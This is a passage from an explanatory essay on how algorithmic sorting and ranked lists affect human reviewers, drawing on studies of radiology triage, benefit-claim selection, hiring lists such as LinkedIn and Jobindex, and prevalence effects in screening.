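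An earlier study by members of the same team supports this explanation. Radiographers read each X-ray immediately and sent patients with suspicious findings for a CT scan the same day, and the median time to a cancer diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. That study changed both when X-rays were read and what happened afterwards. In 2024, AuntMinnie's *Chest x-ray AI triage makes a difference in lung cancer CT routing* reported interim results from LungIMPACT in which patients got CT scans sooner with prioritisation, but this difference disappeared in the full trial.

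Woznitza and colleagues also looked at patients whose cancer the software missed. The 22 patients whose X-ray the software called normal and the radiologist called abnormal had a median time to diagnosis of 50 days, against 38 days for patients whose X-ray both called abnormal, a difference that could be due to chance. The median was 106 days for the 53 patients whose X-ray the software called abnormal and the radiologist called normal. A radiologist's mistaken normal report therefore seems to have delayed diagnosis much more than a low place in the queue did. However, these figures combine days with and without prioritisation, so they don't isolate the effect of moving a case back.

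### When the queue is not the only change

Hospitals often introduce a new queue together with other tools, which makes the queue's effect hard to measure. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026) asked eight radiologists at a Singapore hospital to report 1,054 chest X-rays twice. The first time, they worked in order of arrival without AI. At least four weeks later, they used a list that AI had sorted by urgency and a tool that drafted reports from the AI's findings. The average time from the start of a reporting session to a finished report fell from 876 minutes to 82.

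Sorting alone can't have done this, because it speeds up some cases by delaying others, and the median time fell by 90% even for normal X-rays, which were last in the new order. The drafting tool clearly helped, since the median time radiologists spent on each X-ray fell from 2 minutes to about half a minute.

Faster drafting doesn't seem to account for the whole improvement either. If the radiologists shared the work equally, each had about 130 X-rays. Saving a minute and a half on each would bring the last report forward by a little over three hours and the average report by about half that, but the recorded improvement averaged 13 hours. The radiologists also worked through live lists as part of the department's routine in the first session, while in the second they reported a saved set of X-rays they had already seen.

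The queue's own effect shows most clearly in the difference between categories within each session. Critical and normal X-rays took about equally long without sorting, but with sorting the median time was 19 minutes for critical X-rays and 64 minutes for normal ones. Only 28 X-rays were critical, so the 19-minute median is imprecise.

### Who gets which case

In an office with many reviewers, an algorithm may also decide who handles each case. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) tested this at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where legal analysts prepare penalties against companies. Analysts have nine months from the notice of charges, or up to twelve with an extension, before a case expires and the agency must close it.

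The agency's algorithm produced an ordered list of cases for every analyst, based on each case's complexity and legal deadline and the analyst's available time. It was designed to maximize the number of cases completed. The researchers then randomly assigned the analysts to two groups. One group received the algorithm's lists. For the other, the agency erased the lists and asked managers to distribute the same cases as they saw fit. The final sample had 95 analysts and 1,405 cases.

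Analysts with algorithmic lists were about 5 percentage points less likely to finish a case by the end of the year, when about 40% of all cases were finished. The evidence for this drop is fairly weak. The standard error of the estimate is 2.6 points, and dividing the analysts at random would produce a gap at least as large about 7% of the time. Without adjustment for differences between cases and analysts, the estimated drop is 4.3 points with a standard error of 4.5, which is compatible with no effect.

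Timely completion probably fell because the algorithm was less likely than managers to give complex cases to experienced analysts, and this explanation makes the result more believable. When managers assigned cases, experienced analysts were about 15 percentage points more likely than their colleagues to receive a complex one. Under the algorithm the difference was only 3 points, and the loss in timely completion came mainly from complex cases. Managers also knew who wrote well and who was reliable under pressure, which the agency's data didn't include. But they had fewer analysts than usual, so they may have matched cases more carefully than they normally would.

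The researchers also showed a suggested completion date on randomly chosen cases. These cases were about 4 percentage points more likely to be finished on time, mostly when a manager had assigned them. Part of this gain may have come from analysts delaying the undated cases on their lists. Neither the dates nor the algorithm had a detectable effect on fines or on how often companies appealed.

The experiment shows that an order that looks efficient in theory can lose time if it sends difficult cases to the wrong people. It provides little evidence on whether an algorithm or a manager is better at choosing which cases to read, because both groups drew on the same pool.

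### Cases with no known outcome

A hospital usually reads every X-ray eventually, so it may still find cases its software missed. Even when both the software and the radiologist miss a cancer, the patient is likely to become ill and return. LungIMPACT recorded 33 such patients, with a median time to diagnosis of 177 days. An overpaid benefit claim may never be discovered in this way.

The agency in the thousand-claim example reads 200 claims and learns nothing about the other 800, which becomes a problem when it uses its records to update the algorithm. If it treats unread claims as harmless, its records will show no true cases among the 700 low claims, though there are 8. The updated algorithm will learn that claims like those 8 are harmless, and may score them even lower. If the agency leaves unread claims out of the data, it avoids this error but has no evidence about the low category.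 In both cases, the reviewers may be right about every file they open and still not discover that the algorithm scored 8 true cases low.

The agency could review some low claims at random, but true cases are so rare there that a small sample will often find none. If it reads 50 of the 700 low claims, it has a 55% chance of missing all 8 true cases. To have a 90% chance of finding at least one, it would have to read 175, which is nearly all the reviews it has time for. If the agency takes the 50 reviews from the medium category, it can expect to miss about 3 true cases there and find 0.6 among the low claims.

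A small sample can still detect a serious failure. If one in ten low-scoring claims were true cases, the chance that 50 random reviews would find none is only about half a percent. An agency can also spread out the work by adding a few random reviews each week and combining the results over a year.

### "It only prioritises"

Agencies often defend these systems by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a machine-learning model for Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, to help choose which claims its staff should review. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, the department says the model only helps select cases and that staff will always decide the outcome of the claims they review.

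The department has good reason to select cases carefully, because it can't review every claim closely and a poor method wastes staff time and troubles people whose claims are correct. It estimates that these reviews have saved £1.7 billion so far. It overpaid £9.5 billion across all benefits in 2024–25, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers*.

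Selection can also benefit the people selected. The department uses another model to find child-maintenance arrangements that are likely to break down, so caseworkers can step in early. The National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers* reports the department's own estimate that this keeps an extra 715 cases a month out of arrears.

The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group among the critics quoted by IBTimes UK, says that earlier DWP tools disproportionately selected older people, disabled people and non-UK claimants. It also says that only 21% of reviews find a payment error, so roughly four in five people reviewed go through an intrusive check even though their payments were correct. The department keeps some of the model's criteria secret to stop people from exploiting them, which makes it hard for claimants to find out why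 they were selected.

The 21% figure doesn't show that the selection is poor, because a selection can be far better than chance and still consist mostly of harmless claims, like the high category in the thousand-claim example. To judge the new model, the department would need to know how many errors its staff find in randomly chosen claims, and whether the extra errors the model finds justify the burden on the groups it selects most often. The department has said it would consider alternatives if the model performed badly, but it couldn't work out how many errors the model had missed by counting only those in the selected claims.

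The department correctly says in its defence that a member of staff decides whether a reviewed claimant keeps her money. But that person decides whether the payment is right, not whether the department should have picked the claim, so the decision does not correct an unfair selection. If the model leaves a claim out, staff may never make a decision about it.

New York City's child-protection agency, the Administration for Children's Services (ACS), similarly argues that its algorithms need no public oversight because they only prioritise cases for staff to review. Defector, in an article strongly critical of the agency, reports that ACS has used a score since 2018 to identify children at high risk of severe harm. ACS receives more than 65,000 hotline calls a year and has roughly 50,000 open cases at any time, and it argues that predictive models could help it put its resources where they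 are most useful.

The score uses 279 variables, which include the mother's age, the family's neighbourhood and any past involvement with ACS, even if the agency found no abuse or neglect. The agency's own technical audit found substantial differences between racial and ethnic groups. ACS attributes these partly to real differences in risk and partly to "implicit and systemic biases". Black and Latino people make up 48% of the city's population, but their families were the subject of 82% of investigations in 2024. Defector notes that such disparities predate the algorithms, so the figures don't show that the score made them worse.

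Richard Wexler, who runs an American child-welfare reform group, calls risk algorithms self-fulfilling prophecies. If investigators mistake a family's poverty for neglect, they may well do so again a year later, and the algorithm will appear to have predicted neglect correctly. Examining some districts more than others can be similarly misleading. For example, two districts might each have 1,000 families, 5% of them with a serious problem. If the agency examines 300 families in the first district and 100 in the second, it will find about 15 problems in the first and 5 in the second. An algorithm trained on findings per family will then rate the first district three times as risky, while one trained on findings per family examined will rate the two equally.

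Wexler's objection applies most directly to models that predict the agency's own decisions, such as placing a child in foster care. ACS built its original score from cases in which a child had been severely harmed, an outcome that depends less on investigators' opinions. But using past involvement as an input can create a related problem. A family that ACS investigated without finding anything can receive a higher score because of that investigation, and a higher score makes another review more likely.

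## How a place in a ranked list changes the judgement of a case

A reviewer given a list of 100 applicants ranked by score will usually start at the top and may never reach the bottom. Position bias is a difference in the attention or judgement a case gets because of its place in the order. For example, an applicant in 5th place might get an interview while an equally good one in 60th place doesn't, either because the reviewer never opened the lower CV or because she opened it and rated it less highly.

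An applicant's chance of being picked is the chance that the reviewer opens the CV multiplied by the chance that she picks the applicant after reading it. Suppose reviewers pick 16% of applicants on the first page of a list and 4% on the fourth. If they open 80% of the CVs on the first page and 40% on the fourth, they pick 20% of the CVs they read on the first page and 10% on the fourth. The fourfold gap is then the product of a twofold gap in attention (which CVs they open) and a twofold gap in judgement (which applicants they pick after reading).

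Neither gap is necessarily due to bias, since the applicants on the first page may be better. To measure position bias, a researcher has to compare equally good cases at different places in the list.

### Reading the whole list or stopping early

*The Initial Screening Order Problem* (Alvarez, Mastropietro and Ruggieri, 2023) presents a model of how people search a list, based on four months with recruiters at a large European company. The recruiters chose how to order the applicants, for example by surname, and sometimes read only part of the list rather than every application. They aimed to spend a minute on each applicant, looked mainly for people who met the basic requirements, and had to fill quotas, often based on gender.

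In the model, a reviewer has to choose *k* people. In the "best-*k*" version, she scores everyone and takes the *k* highest. In the "good-*k*" version, she sets a minimum score and stops as soon as *k* people have reached it. The researchers also compare a consistent reviewer with one who tires and whose scores therefore depend on how many files she has already read.

An invented list of twelve applicants shows the differences for *k* = 5. The minimum score is 70, and at least two of the five must be women. The tiring reviewer takes one point off each applicant's score for every file already read.

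| Place | Applicant | True score | Reads all, takes best five | Stops at five good enough | Stops at five, but tires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Woman | 75 | | picked | 75, picked |
| 2 | Man | 62 | | | 61 |
| 3 | Man | 84 | picked | picked | 82, picked |
| 4 | Woman | 66 | | | 63 |
| 5 | Man | 73 | | picked | 69 |
| 6 | Woman | 80 | picked | picked | 75, picked |
| 7 | Man | 60 | | | 54 |
| 8 | Woman | 75 | | picked | 68 |
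| 9 | Woman | 68 | | unread | 60 |
| 10 | Woman | 88 | picked | unread | 79, picked |
| 11 | Man | 79 | picked | unread | 69 |
| 12 | Man | 92 | picked | unread | 81, picked |

The consistent reviewer who stops early never reads the two best applicants, who are ranked 10th and 12th. She judges everyone she reads correctly, so she misses these two only because she stops before reaching them.

The tiring reviewer picks the woman in 1st place and rejects the woman in 8th, though both deserve a score of 75. The reviewer's shortlist includes three women, so anyone who checked only the quota would find nothing wrong. Tiredness harms candidates late in the list. Alvarez and colleagues assume that women and men are spread evenly through it, in which case both groups lose about as much on average. If an algorithm put one group lower, that group would lose more.

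Tiredness doesn't always produce a worse shortlist. In the example, harsher marking kept the reviewer reading until she found the two strongest applicants. Her five have an average true score of 84, compared with 77 for the consistent reviewer who stopped at 8th place. Alvarez and colleagues simulated filling six places from 120 applicants, 10,000 times for each setting. In pools with few strong applicants and a high minimum score, growing random error made the shortlist noticeably worse, but growing harshness hardly did. Reading the whole pool could give worse results than stopping early, because the reviewer was most tired when she scored the last applicants.

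The simulations also show that stopping early is harmless if the list is in perfect order of quality, because the first six good applicants are then the best six. Even a moderately accurate order gets close to that result. A tiring reviewer therefore benefits from a well-sorted list, because she can stop sooner. How much she benefits depends on how fast people tire, which the researchers assumed rather than measured. In their random-error version, the typical error on the 101st applicant is half the whole scale, which seems extreme.

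### How far down people pick

In *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?*, Fabris, Rus and colleagues (2025) recruited 142 people in Europe through an online platform and asked them to shortlist applicants for ten jobs, from factory operative to frontend developer. Each participant saw lists of either 10 or 20 invented profiles and had to pick either one or three per job. If place in the list made no difference and all the applicants were equally good, half the picks would come from the bottom half.

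| Condition | Picks from bottom half | Alternative condition | Picks from bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants differ widely | 18% | Applicants much alike | 31% |
| Full profile needs a click | 22% | Full profile on screen | 27% |
| 20 applicants | 23% | 10 applicants | 26% |
| Pick one | 23% | Pick three | 26% |
| Told that an AI selected the applicants | 24% | Told nothing | 25% |

The 31% figure is better evidence of position bias than the 18% figure. For the jobs behind the 31% figure, the researchers had designed all the applicants to be about equally suitable, yet participants still took fewer than a third of their picks from the bottom half. For the jobs behind the 18% figure, the researchers had made some applicants clearly better than others, and the better ones were usually higher up, so much of the preference for the top half was probably good sense.

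The effect of the click comes from attention. The profiles and their order were the same in both conditions, and participants could read everything in either, but one extra click per person lowered the bottom half's share by 5 percentage points. The researchers had expected the opposite, because full profiles make the page longer to scroll through. Telling participants that an AI had selected the applicants made no detectable difference.

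The participants were not professional recruiters, and nobody's job depended on their choices, so the researchers also watched 12 people with recruiting experience do a shorter version of the task while thinking aloud. Most worked from the top down. Several compared later applicants with the first strong one they found, so place in the list can affect judgement as well as attention. Four said that neither the order nor the applicants' backgrounds would influence them. Most guessed that the list was sorted by experience or matching skills, but it was sorted by an overall suitability rating. A recruiter who makes that mistake may stop reading too soon because they believe everyone further down has less experience.

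### Equal visibility and unequal shortlists

Designers of ranking software often try to make hiring fairer by giving different groups equally prominent places. Fabris and colleagues tested whether equal prominence leads to equal shortlisting. Half of their applicants had European names and half had names from countries such as Nigeria, India and Turkey, and the two groups were equally suitable by design. The researchers listed the applicants in three orders, one that followed the suitability ratings, one that usually put Europeans first, and one that usually put non-Europeans first.

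When the list followed the ratings, European and non-European applicants were about equally visible, but non-Europeans were still 12% less likely to be shortlisted. The gap grew to 22% when Europeans were listed first and shrank to 1% when non-Europeans were, so the top places only brought non-Europeans about level with Europeans.

The imbalance was greatest in the tasks where participants relied most on the order. In those tasks, putting Europeans first left non-Europeans 41% less likely to make the shortlist, while putting non-Europeans first gave them no advantage. Where participants relied less on the order, the gap was 4% or less whichever group came first. The researchers grouped the tasks by where participants' picks turned out to fall, so other differences between the tasks may explain part of this contrast.

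Fabris and colleagues suggest that reviewers study only applicants who seem likely to be worth the effort, and that a low place in the list and a foreign background both count against an applicant when reviewers make that choice. An applicant with a foreign background is still at a disadvantage even with a high place.

Names alone don't seem to have lowered applicants' chances. Non-European applicants with European employers and degrees made the shortlist 18% of the time, compared with 17% for Europeans. Recent migrants, whose profiles named foreign employers and universities, made it 12% of the time. The researchers had also described these migrants' experience in less usual terms, as real newcomers might. Separate raters who saw neither names nor organisations also scored the migrants' profiles slightly lower, so some of the disadvantage probably came from wording, which reordering the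 list would not correct.

### Who is near the top, and whom recruiters contact

LinkedIn's Talent Search gives recruiters a ranked list of people who match a query, 25 to a page. For *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (2026), Behzad, Devic and colleagues ran 78 searches from New York and collected about 26,000 candidates. To test whether women ranked lower than would be expected from their numbers, they focused on searches for specific positions, where they could retrieve nearly the complete list.

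In almost all of these searches, women made up a smaller share of the first 25 places than of the whole list. The gap had nearly disappeared by about 75th place. A recruiter who read only the first page would therefore see too few women, even though the first four pages together gave a balanced selection.

LinkedIn described a method in 2019 that should prevent this. If women make up 40% of the candidates for a search, the method puts 4 women in the first 10 places and 10 in the first 25. LinkedIn reported that, on average, the most under-represented group's share of the first 100 places rose from about 77% to about 99% of what it should be. At the end of each of the first four pages, the audit found a significantly larger shortfall than LinkedIn's figure. Women were still short of places after Behzad and colleagues subtracted the imbalance that is unavoidable at the top of a list, where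 a single first place must go to either a man or a woman.

The lists also changed from day to day. When the researchers repeated a search on later days, women were about 7 percentage points more likely than men to have dropped out of the first 25 or 50 places. A recruiter who returns to a search after a few days is therefore somewhat less likely to find the same women than the same men.

The comparison with LinkedIn's target uses only 12 searches, and the researchers inferred gender mainly from first names. They also used a cheaper version of the service that shows only people within three connections of the account holder. Above all, an audit of the list can't show whom recruiters choose.

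*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) draws on data about both the list of recommended candidates and the recruiters' choices. Kaya works for Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, whose recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for suitable candidates. Since 2023, software has offered them 100 recommended candidates for each job, which they can check before doing their own search or ignore. The screen hides candidates' names, photographs and gender.

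The study covers 58,765 jobs over 27 months. It divides the share of available women whom recruiters reached at each stage by the share of available men they reached, so a ratio of 1 means parity.

| Stage | Recruiter ignored the recommendations | Recruiter checked them |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the summary | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Opened the CV | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Contacted the person | 0.81 | 0.85 |

If Jobindex had contacted the software's top candidates, the ratio would have been 0.70. The recruiters did better than that, but women were already under-represented in the summaries they saw. Their later choices partly made up for this, because after seeing a summary they were about 16 to 18% more likely to contact a woman than a man. That figure comes from dividing the ratio for people contacted by the ratio for summaries seen. In the experiment by Fabris and colleagues, by contrast, people's choices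 created a gap that wasn't in the list.

Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and software together produced the fairest results. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on stages, because recruiters chose when to check the recommendations, partly based on the job's difficulty and sector. The difference between 0.81 and 0.85 could reflect the kinds of job in each column. The ratios also compare women and men across the whole database, so a month with many vacancies in male-dominated trades would lower them even if every recruiter were fair. However, when the researchers compared people within occupational categories, men were still over-represented in about 85% of them.

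### Third of twelve or sixth of twenty-four

A reviewer may react to a rank even when she hasn't seen the list it comes from. In *How rank position and list length shape people's evaluations*, Barnea and two colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between an employee ranked 3rd of 12 and one ranked 6th of 24. Both are a quarter of the way down their list, but people preferred to hire the one from the shorter list.

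Bocconi University's *Second out of 8 or Fourth out of 16?* reports the effect in eight preregistered experiments with more than 4,400 participants in total. In one, managers with hiring experience preferred the employee from the shorter list even when they saw both employees side by side. In a laboratory experiment with a real choice, most people took a pen described as 2nd of 8 over an identical one described as 4th of 16.

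The researchers' explanation is that people notice how many steps an option is from the top more readily than its proportional position in the list. Third place is two steps from first, and sixth place is five. The preference weakened when the description emphasised how many alternatives ranked below the option. Managers who saw percentiles instead of ranks no longer favoured the employee from the shorter list.

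A very slight preference for the shorter list can be reasonable. If both departments are random samples of the same workforce, then on average 3/13 of that workforce, or 23.1%, is better than the person ranked 3rd of 12, and 6/25, or 24%, is better than the person ranked 6th of 24. Someone who had to choose without other information could sensibly use that difference of less than one percentage point. But this can't explain the experiment with water bottles, in which people preferred the bottle from the shorter list although its percentile was worse.

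In an agency that ranks each day's claims separately, the third claim on a quiet day could therefore seem more urgent than the sixth on a day with twice as many claims, even if both have the same score. The participants in these experiments knew little except the rank, so a reviewer with a full file may be less easily swayed by it.

### When choosing from a shortlist helps

An algorithm can also remove most of the list and leave the reviewer to choose from the rest. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) uses a mathematical model to study when an algorithm and a person together are more likely to find the best option than either alone. In the model, the algorithm ranks *n* options imperfectly and shows its top *k* to the person, who picks one according to her own imperfect ranking.

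In the paper's main model, a ranking is less likely the more pairs it puts in the wrong order. Its probability is proportional to e^(−φ*d*), where *d* is the number of wrong pairs and a higher φ means greater accuracy. In an example with three applicants and φ at about 0.69, each additional wrong pair halves the probability.

| Ranking | Wrong pairs | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Best, middle, worst | 0 | 8 in 21 |
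| Best, worst, middle | 1 | 4 in 21 |
| Middle, best, worst | 1 | 4 in 21 |
| Middle, worst, best | 2 | 2 in 21 |
| Worst, best, middle | 2 | 2 in 21 |
| Worst, middle, best | 3 | 1 in 21 |

Alone, the algorithm or an equally accurate reviewer puts the best applicant first 12 times in 21, or 57% of the time. Now let the algorithm show its top two. It shows the best applicant with the middle one 12 times in 21, and the reviewer then picks correctly with a chance of 14 in 21. It shows the best with the worst 6 times in 21, and her chance is then 16 in 21. Together they find the best applicant with a probability of

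(12/21 × 14/21) + (6/21 × 16/21) ≈ 60%.

The small gain comes only from combining two independent opinions. The algorithm sometimes removes an applicant whom the reviewer would wrongly have preferred, and she sometimes corrects its order of the remaining two. Donahue and colleagues prove that in this model, the reviewer and algorithm together always do better than either alone if they are equally accurate and rank independently, and if the shortlist has two names.

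The result reverses if the reviewer anchors completely on the order she sees. She then treats the algorithm's ranking as the truth, and her own errors scatter around that ranking. With the same accuracy as before, she picks the algorithm's first choice two times in three and its second choice one time in three, whoever they are. The first choice is the best applicant 12 times in 21 and the second choice 6 times in 21, so the pair's chance of success is

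(12/21 × 2/3) + (6/21 × 1/3) ≈ 48%.

Donahue and colleagues prove that when a reviewer is completely anchored on an algorithm's ranking, the two together always do worse than the algorithm alone, however accurate either of them is. The anchored reviewer has no knowledge of her own to contribute, so when she departs from the algorithm's first choice she does so at random, and usually replaces a better applicant with a worse one. In practice, an anchored reviewer might accept the first name every time, and she would then do exactly as well as the algorithm.

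Real reviewers are likely to fall somewhere between the two extremes. In simulations with five options, the reviewer and algorithm together still did better than either alone if the anchoring was weak or the shortlist was short. With strong anchoring, the best shortlist could have only one option, which leaves the decision to the algorithm.

Differences in accuracy matter too, and the reviewer's accuracy matters more because she makes the final choice. When she and an algorithm rank three options independently, a reviewer who gets the whole order right a little under 60% of the time can still gain slightly from an algorithm that gets it right a little under 50% of the time. If the algorithm is more accurate by the same margin, the pair does worse than the algorithm alone.

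*Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar et al., 2025) shows that an algorithm whose preferences differ from a reviewer's can help her more than one that shares them. In the paper's example, a driver choosing among three routes confuses the best with the second best 10% of the time. A navigation app shows her its top two routes. If it wrongly ranks the third route above the second, she sees only the best and the third, and always chooses correctly. An app that shared her preferences would show her the two routes she confuses. A mistaken algorithm helps only if it includes the best option.

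### The cases that came just before

The order of a list also determines which cases a reviewer has just seen when she reaches the next one. In *Daily Horizons*, Simonsohn and Gino (2013) examined more than 9,000 MBA applicant interviews conducted over ten years. An interviewer sees only a few applicants a day, and they suspected that she treats each day's group as a small version of the whole pool, a habit psychologists call narrow bracketing. If she expects to recommend about half of all applicants, she would avoid recommending much more than half of those she meets on any one day. As they predicted, interviewers who had already given high ratings that day tended to rate the next applicant lower.

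Interviewers see too few applicants in a day for it to be sensible to hold each day's recommendations to their usual share. Suppose half of all applicants deserve a recommendation and an interviewer sees four a day in random order. She will meet three or four deserving applicants on 5 days in 16. If she never recommended more than two a day, she would turn away about 19% of the deserving applicants she met. Real interviewers are only reluctant to exceed their usual share, so they should turn away fewer.

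The result comes from one university. According to Knowledge at Wharton, it was neither Harvard nor Wharton, where the two researchers worked. Journals have since retracted several of Gino's other papers over doubts about their data. Many Co-Authors, a website where her co-authors report who collected the data for their joint work, includes this study. Evidence from other researchers is therefore especially useful.

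Alvarez and colleagues describe two studies, both done with colleges, of how order affects judgement. Echterhoff and co-workers found that admissions officers treated the same applicant more favourably after weaker applicants than after stronger ones. Wang and co-workers found that when grading software used alphabetical order by default, work of the same quality received different grades depending on the student's surname.

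The admissions officers may have been comparing each applicant with the last one instead of rationing their approvals. Either habit puts someone who follows strong applicants at a disadvantage. But an interviewer who rations her recommendations by the day starts afresh each morning, while one who compares consecutive applicants could still be influenced by the last person she saw the previous afternoon.

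Either habit could cause trouble in a ranked list, where the strongest cases are next to one another. A reviewer who starts at the top may see ten deserving cases in a row. If she hesitates to approve them all, the later ones are at a disadvantage because the algorithm correctly placed them after other strong cases.

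## How reading cases in sorted groups shifts the reviewer's standard

Sorting also changes how common true cases are in each category. In the thousand-claim example, 30% of claims in the high category were true cases, compared with about 1% in the low category and 5% overall. A reviewer who works through one category at a time may therefore start to require more or less evidence before she flags a claim.

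### How much evidence each category calls for

Some of this adjustment is sensible. Under the expected-loss rule, a reviewer should flag a case when its chance of being true is above *a*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is the loss from a false alarm and *b* the loss from a miss. That chance depends on the prevalence of true cases in the pile, *p*, and on the evidence in the file. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more common it is among true cases than among harmless ones, so the odd invoice from the earlier example has a likelihood ratio of 3.

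Before she opens the file, the odds that the case is true are *p*/(1 − *p*). Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after she has read it. A chance above *a*/(*a* + *b*) is the same as odds above *a*/*b*, so she should flag the case when

likelihood ratio > (1 − *p*)/*p* × *a*/*b*.

Suppose a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

| Pile | Prevalence | (1 − *p*)/*p* | Flag if the likelihood ratio is above |
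|---|---|---|---|
| Unsorted | 5% | 19 | 1 |
| High | 30% | 2.3 | 0.12 |
| Low | about 1.1% (8 in 700) | 86.5 | 4.6 |

In the unsorted pile, the reviewer should flag any claim whose contents point even slightly towards a fault. In the high category, she should flag even claims that look ordinary, and clear one only if its contents are at least eight times as common among harmless claims as among faulty ones. In the low category, an odd invoice is no longer enough reason to flag a claim.

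A reviewer who follows this rule makes fewer errors of both kinds without getting any better at reading files. Suppose the earlier reviewer, who had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, has time to read all 1,000 claims and always uses the best threshold. If the strength of the evidence follows one bell curve for true cases and another, equally wide, for harmless ones, she can expect these results.

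| Pile | Sensitivity | Specificity | True cases flagged | Harmless claims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 98% | 53% | 29.4 of 30 | 33 of 70 |
| Medium | 88% | 83% | 10.5 of 12 | 31 of 188 |
| Low | 64% | 96% | 5.1 of 8 | 26 of 692 |
| All three categories | 90% | 90% | 45 of 50 | 90 of 950 |
| Same claims, unsorted | 86% | 86% | 43 of 50 | 137 of 950 |

The gain comes from the algorithm's information, which she uses by being lenient with some piles and strict with others. But she now catches only 5 of the 8 true cases in the low category, when she would have caught about 7 of them in the unsorted pile. The algorithm put these claims in the wrong category, and that error makes her harder to convince.

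### Counting the same evidence twice

The table applies only if the algorithm hasn't already used the reviewer's evidence. If it has, she needs the likelihood ratio for that evidence among cases in the same category, which can be much closer to 1.

Suppose the odd invoice appears in 30 of the 50 true cases and 190 of the 950 harmless claims, so it is three times as common in true cases. The algorithm also uses the invoice to sort claims, so the high category has it in 27 of its 30 true cases and 56 of its 70 harmless claims. A high claim with the invoice therefore has a 27 in 83 chance of being true, or about 33%. A reviewer who ignores the overlap between the category and the invoice arrives at 56%, as in the earlier example. If her agency suspends payments when a fault is more likely than not, she will wrongly suspend payment on this claim.

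Overlap can also make the reviewer too confident in the low category. Most claims there look tidy because the algorithm put tidy claims there, so she learns little from a tidy file that she didn't already know from the label.

The risk is probably greatest when the algorithm and the reviewer study the same material, as they do with X-rays. A benefits officer can learn something new by telephoning the claimant, but a radiologist looking at the image the software has just scored has to judge how much of her own impression the score already reflects. Nobody can tell her how much weight to give each.

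### Radiologists with a list that is half cancer

In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) examined how radiologists' decisions change when cancer is common among the images they read. They used 758 mammograms from routine screening at Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden between 2010 and 2013. Half came from women diagnosed with breast cancer within two years, and half from women who stayed healthy. The original radiologists had read these images during ordinary screening, where well under 1% of women have cancer.

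Three radiologists read all 758 examinations again. Two of them split the first readings, and the third did the second readings. If either reader flagged an examination, two of the three discussed it and decided whether they would recall the woman for further tests. Nobody told them how common cancer was in the list. After a six-week break they repeated the process with AI software, which gave each examination a score from 0 to 100 and marked suspicious areas. The cut-off for a positive result was 40, which an earlier study had chosen to match the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening.

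| Reading | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers recalled (of 379) | Healthy women recalled (of 379) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% | 232 | 6 |
| Half-cancer list, no AI | 81% | 67% | 307 | 124 |
| Half-cancer list, with AI | 75% | 86% | 284 | 53 |

The original specificity comes from 373 correctly cleared women out of 379. The study's abstract misprints the count as 323.

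Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that the radiologists in the study gradually noticed how much cancer they were seeing and unconsciously lowered their standard for flagging a case. Seeing the AI's results then moved them back towards the AI's standard. The AI alone flagged 69% of the cancers and cleared 96% of the healthy women. With its output on screen, the individual readers withdrew 168 of their flags and added 6. About two-thirds of the withdrawals were correct, but some followed a wrong AI result. The final decisions missed 39 cancers that the group had caught without AI and caught 16 that it had missed.

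The software was set up for ordinary screening, so it applied a strict standard to this list when a lenient one was appropriate. Using it led to 23 more missed cancers and 71 fewer recalls of healthy women. On this list, that trade was worthwhile only if a missed cancer is less than about three times as bad as an unnecessary recall. An office could have the same problem if it sorted its cases with one algorithm and then gave reviewers of the high category a second tool with a cut-off meant for all cases.

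It is much less certain that prevalence caused the difference between the first two rows. Different radiologists produced them. The original radiologists could see the woman's biopsy history and any symptoms she had reported, while the study radiologists had only the images from that visit. A false alarm in the study also didn't send a healthy woman for tests, so the readers had less reason to avoid raising one. Two of the three readers co-wrote the study.

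As a rough estimate from the bell-curve model, if the original radiologists had simply lowered their standard until they caught 81% of the cancers, their specificity would have fallen to about 94%. The study radiologists' specificity was 67%, so a lower standard alone can't explain most of the extra false alarms. They were also considerably worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue, perhaps because they had less information.

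The study didn't isolate the effect of prevalence, because the radiologists read the images only in a list where half the examinations showed cancer, and not also scattered among thousands of healthy ones. It also didn't test how they read a group of low-risk cases, though Al-Bazzaz and colleagues expect readers to become stricter with such a group. In practice, true cases rarely make up half of a category. In the Swedish MASAI trial, radiologists found cancer in about 7% of the examinations in the highest of the ten score groups.

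### Searching for things that are rarely there

Psychologists have tested many times, mostly with volunteers, whether people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in a clutter of overlapping, half-transparent photographs. When the researchers reduced the share of pictures containing a tool from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of the tools, up from 7%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect.

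A much larger data set comes from a baggage-screening game. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rare and common items were different, so some of the rare ones may also have been harder to see. Still, the result suggests that reviewers can miss a rare kind of fault even in a pile where faults in general are fairly common.

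*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews why people miss more targets when targets are rare. An earlier meta-analysis by Horowitz found that rarity makes people require more evidence before they report a target, but leaves their ability to tell targets from other things about the same. A leading theory adds that people also give up the search sooner. For a claims reviewer, the first change would mean reading a suspicious invoice and letting it pass, and the second would mean closing the file before reaching it.

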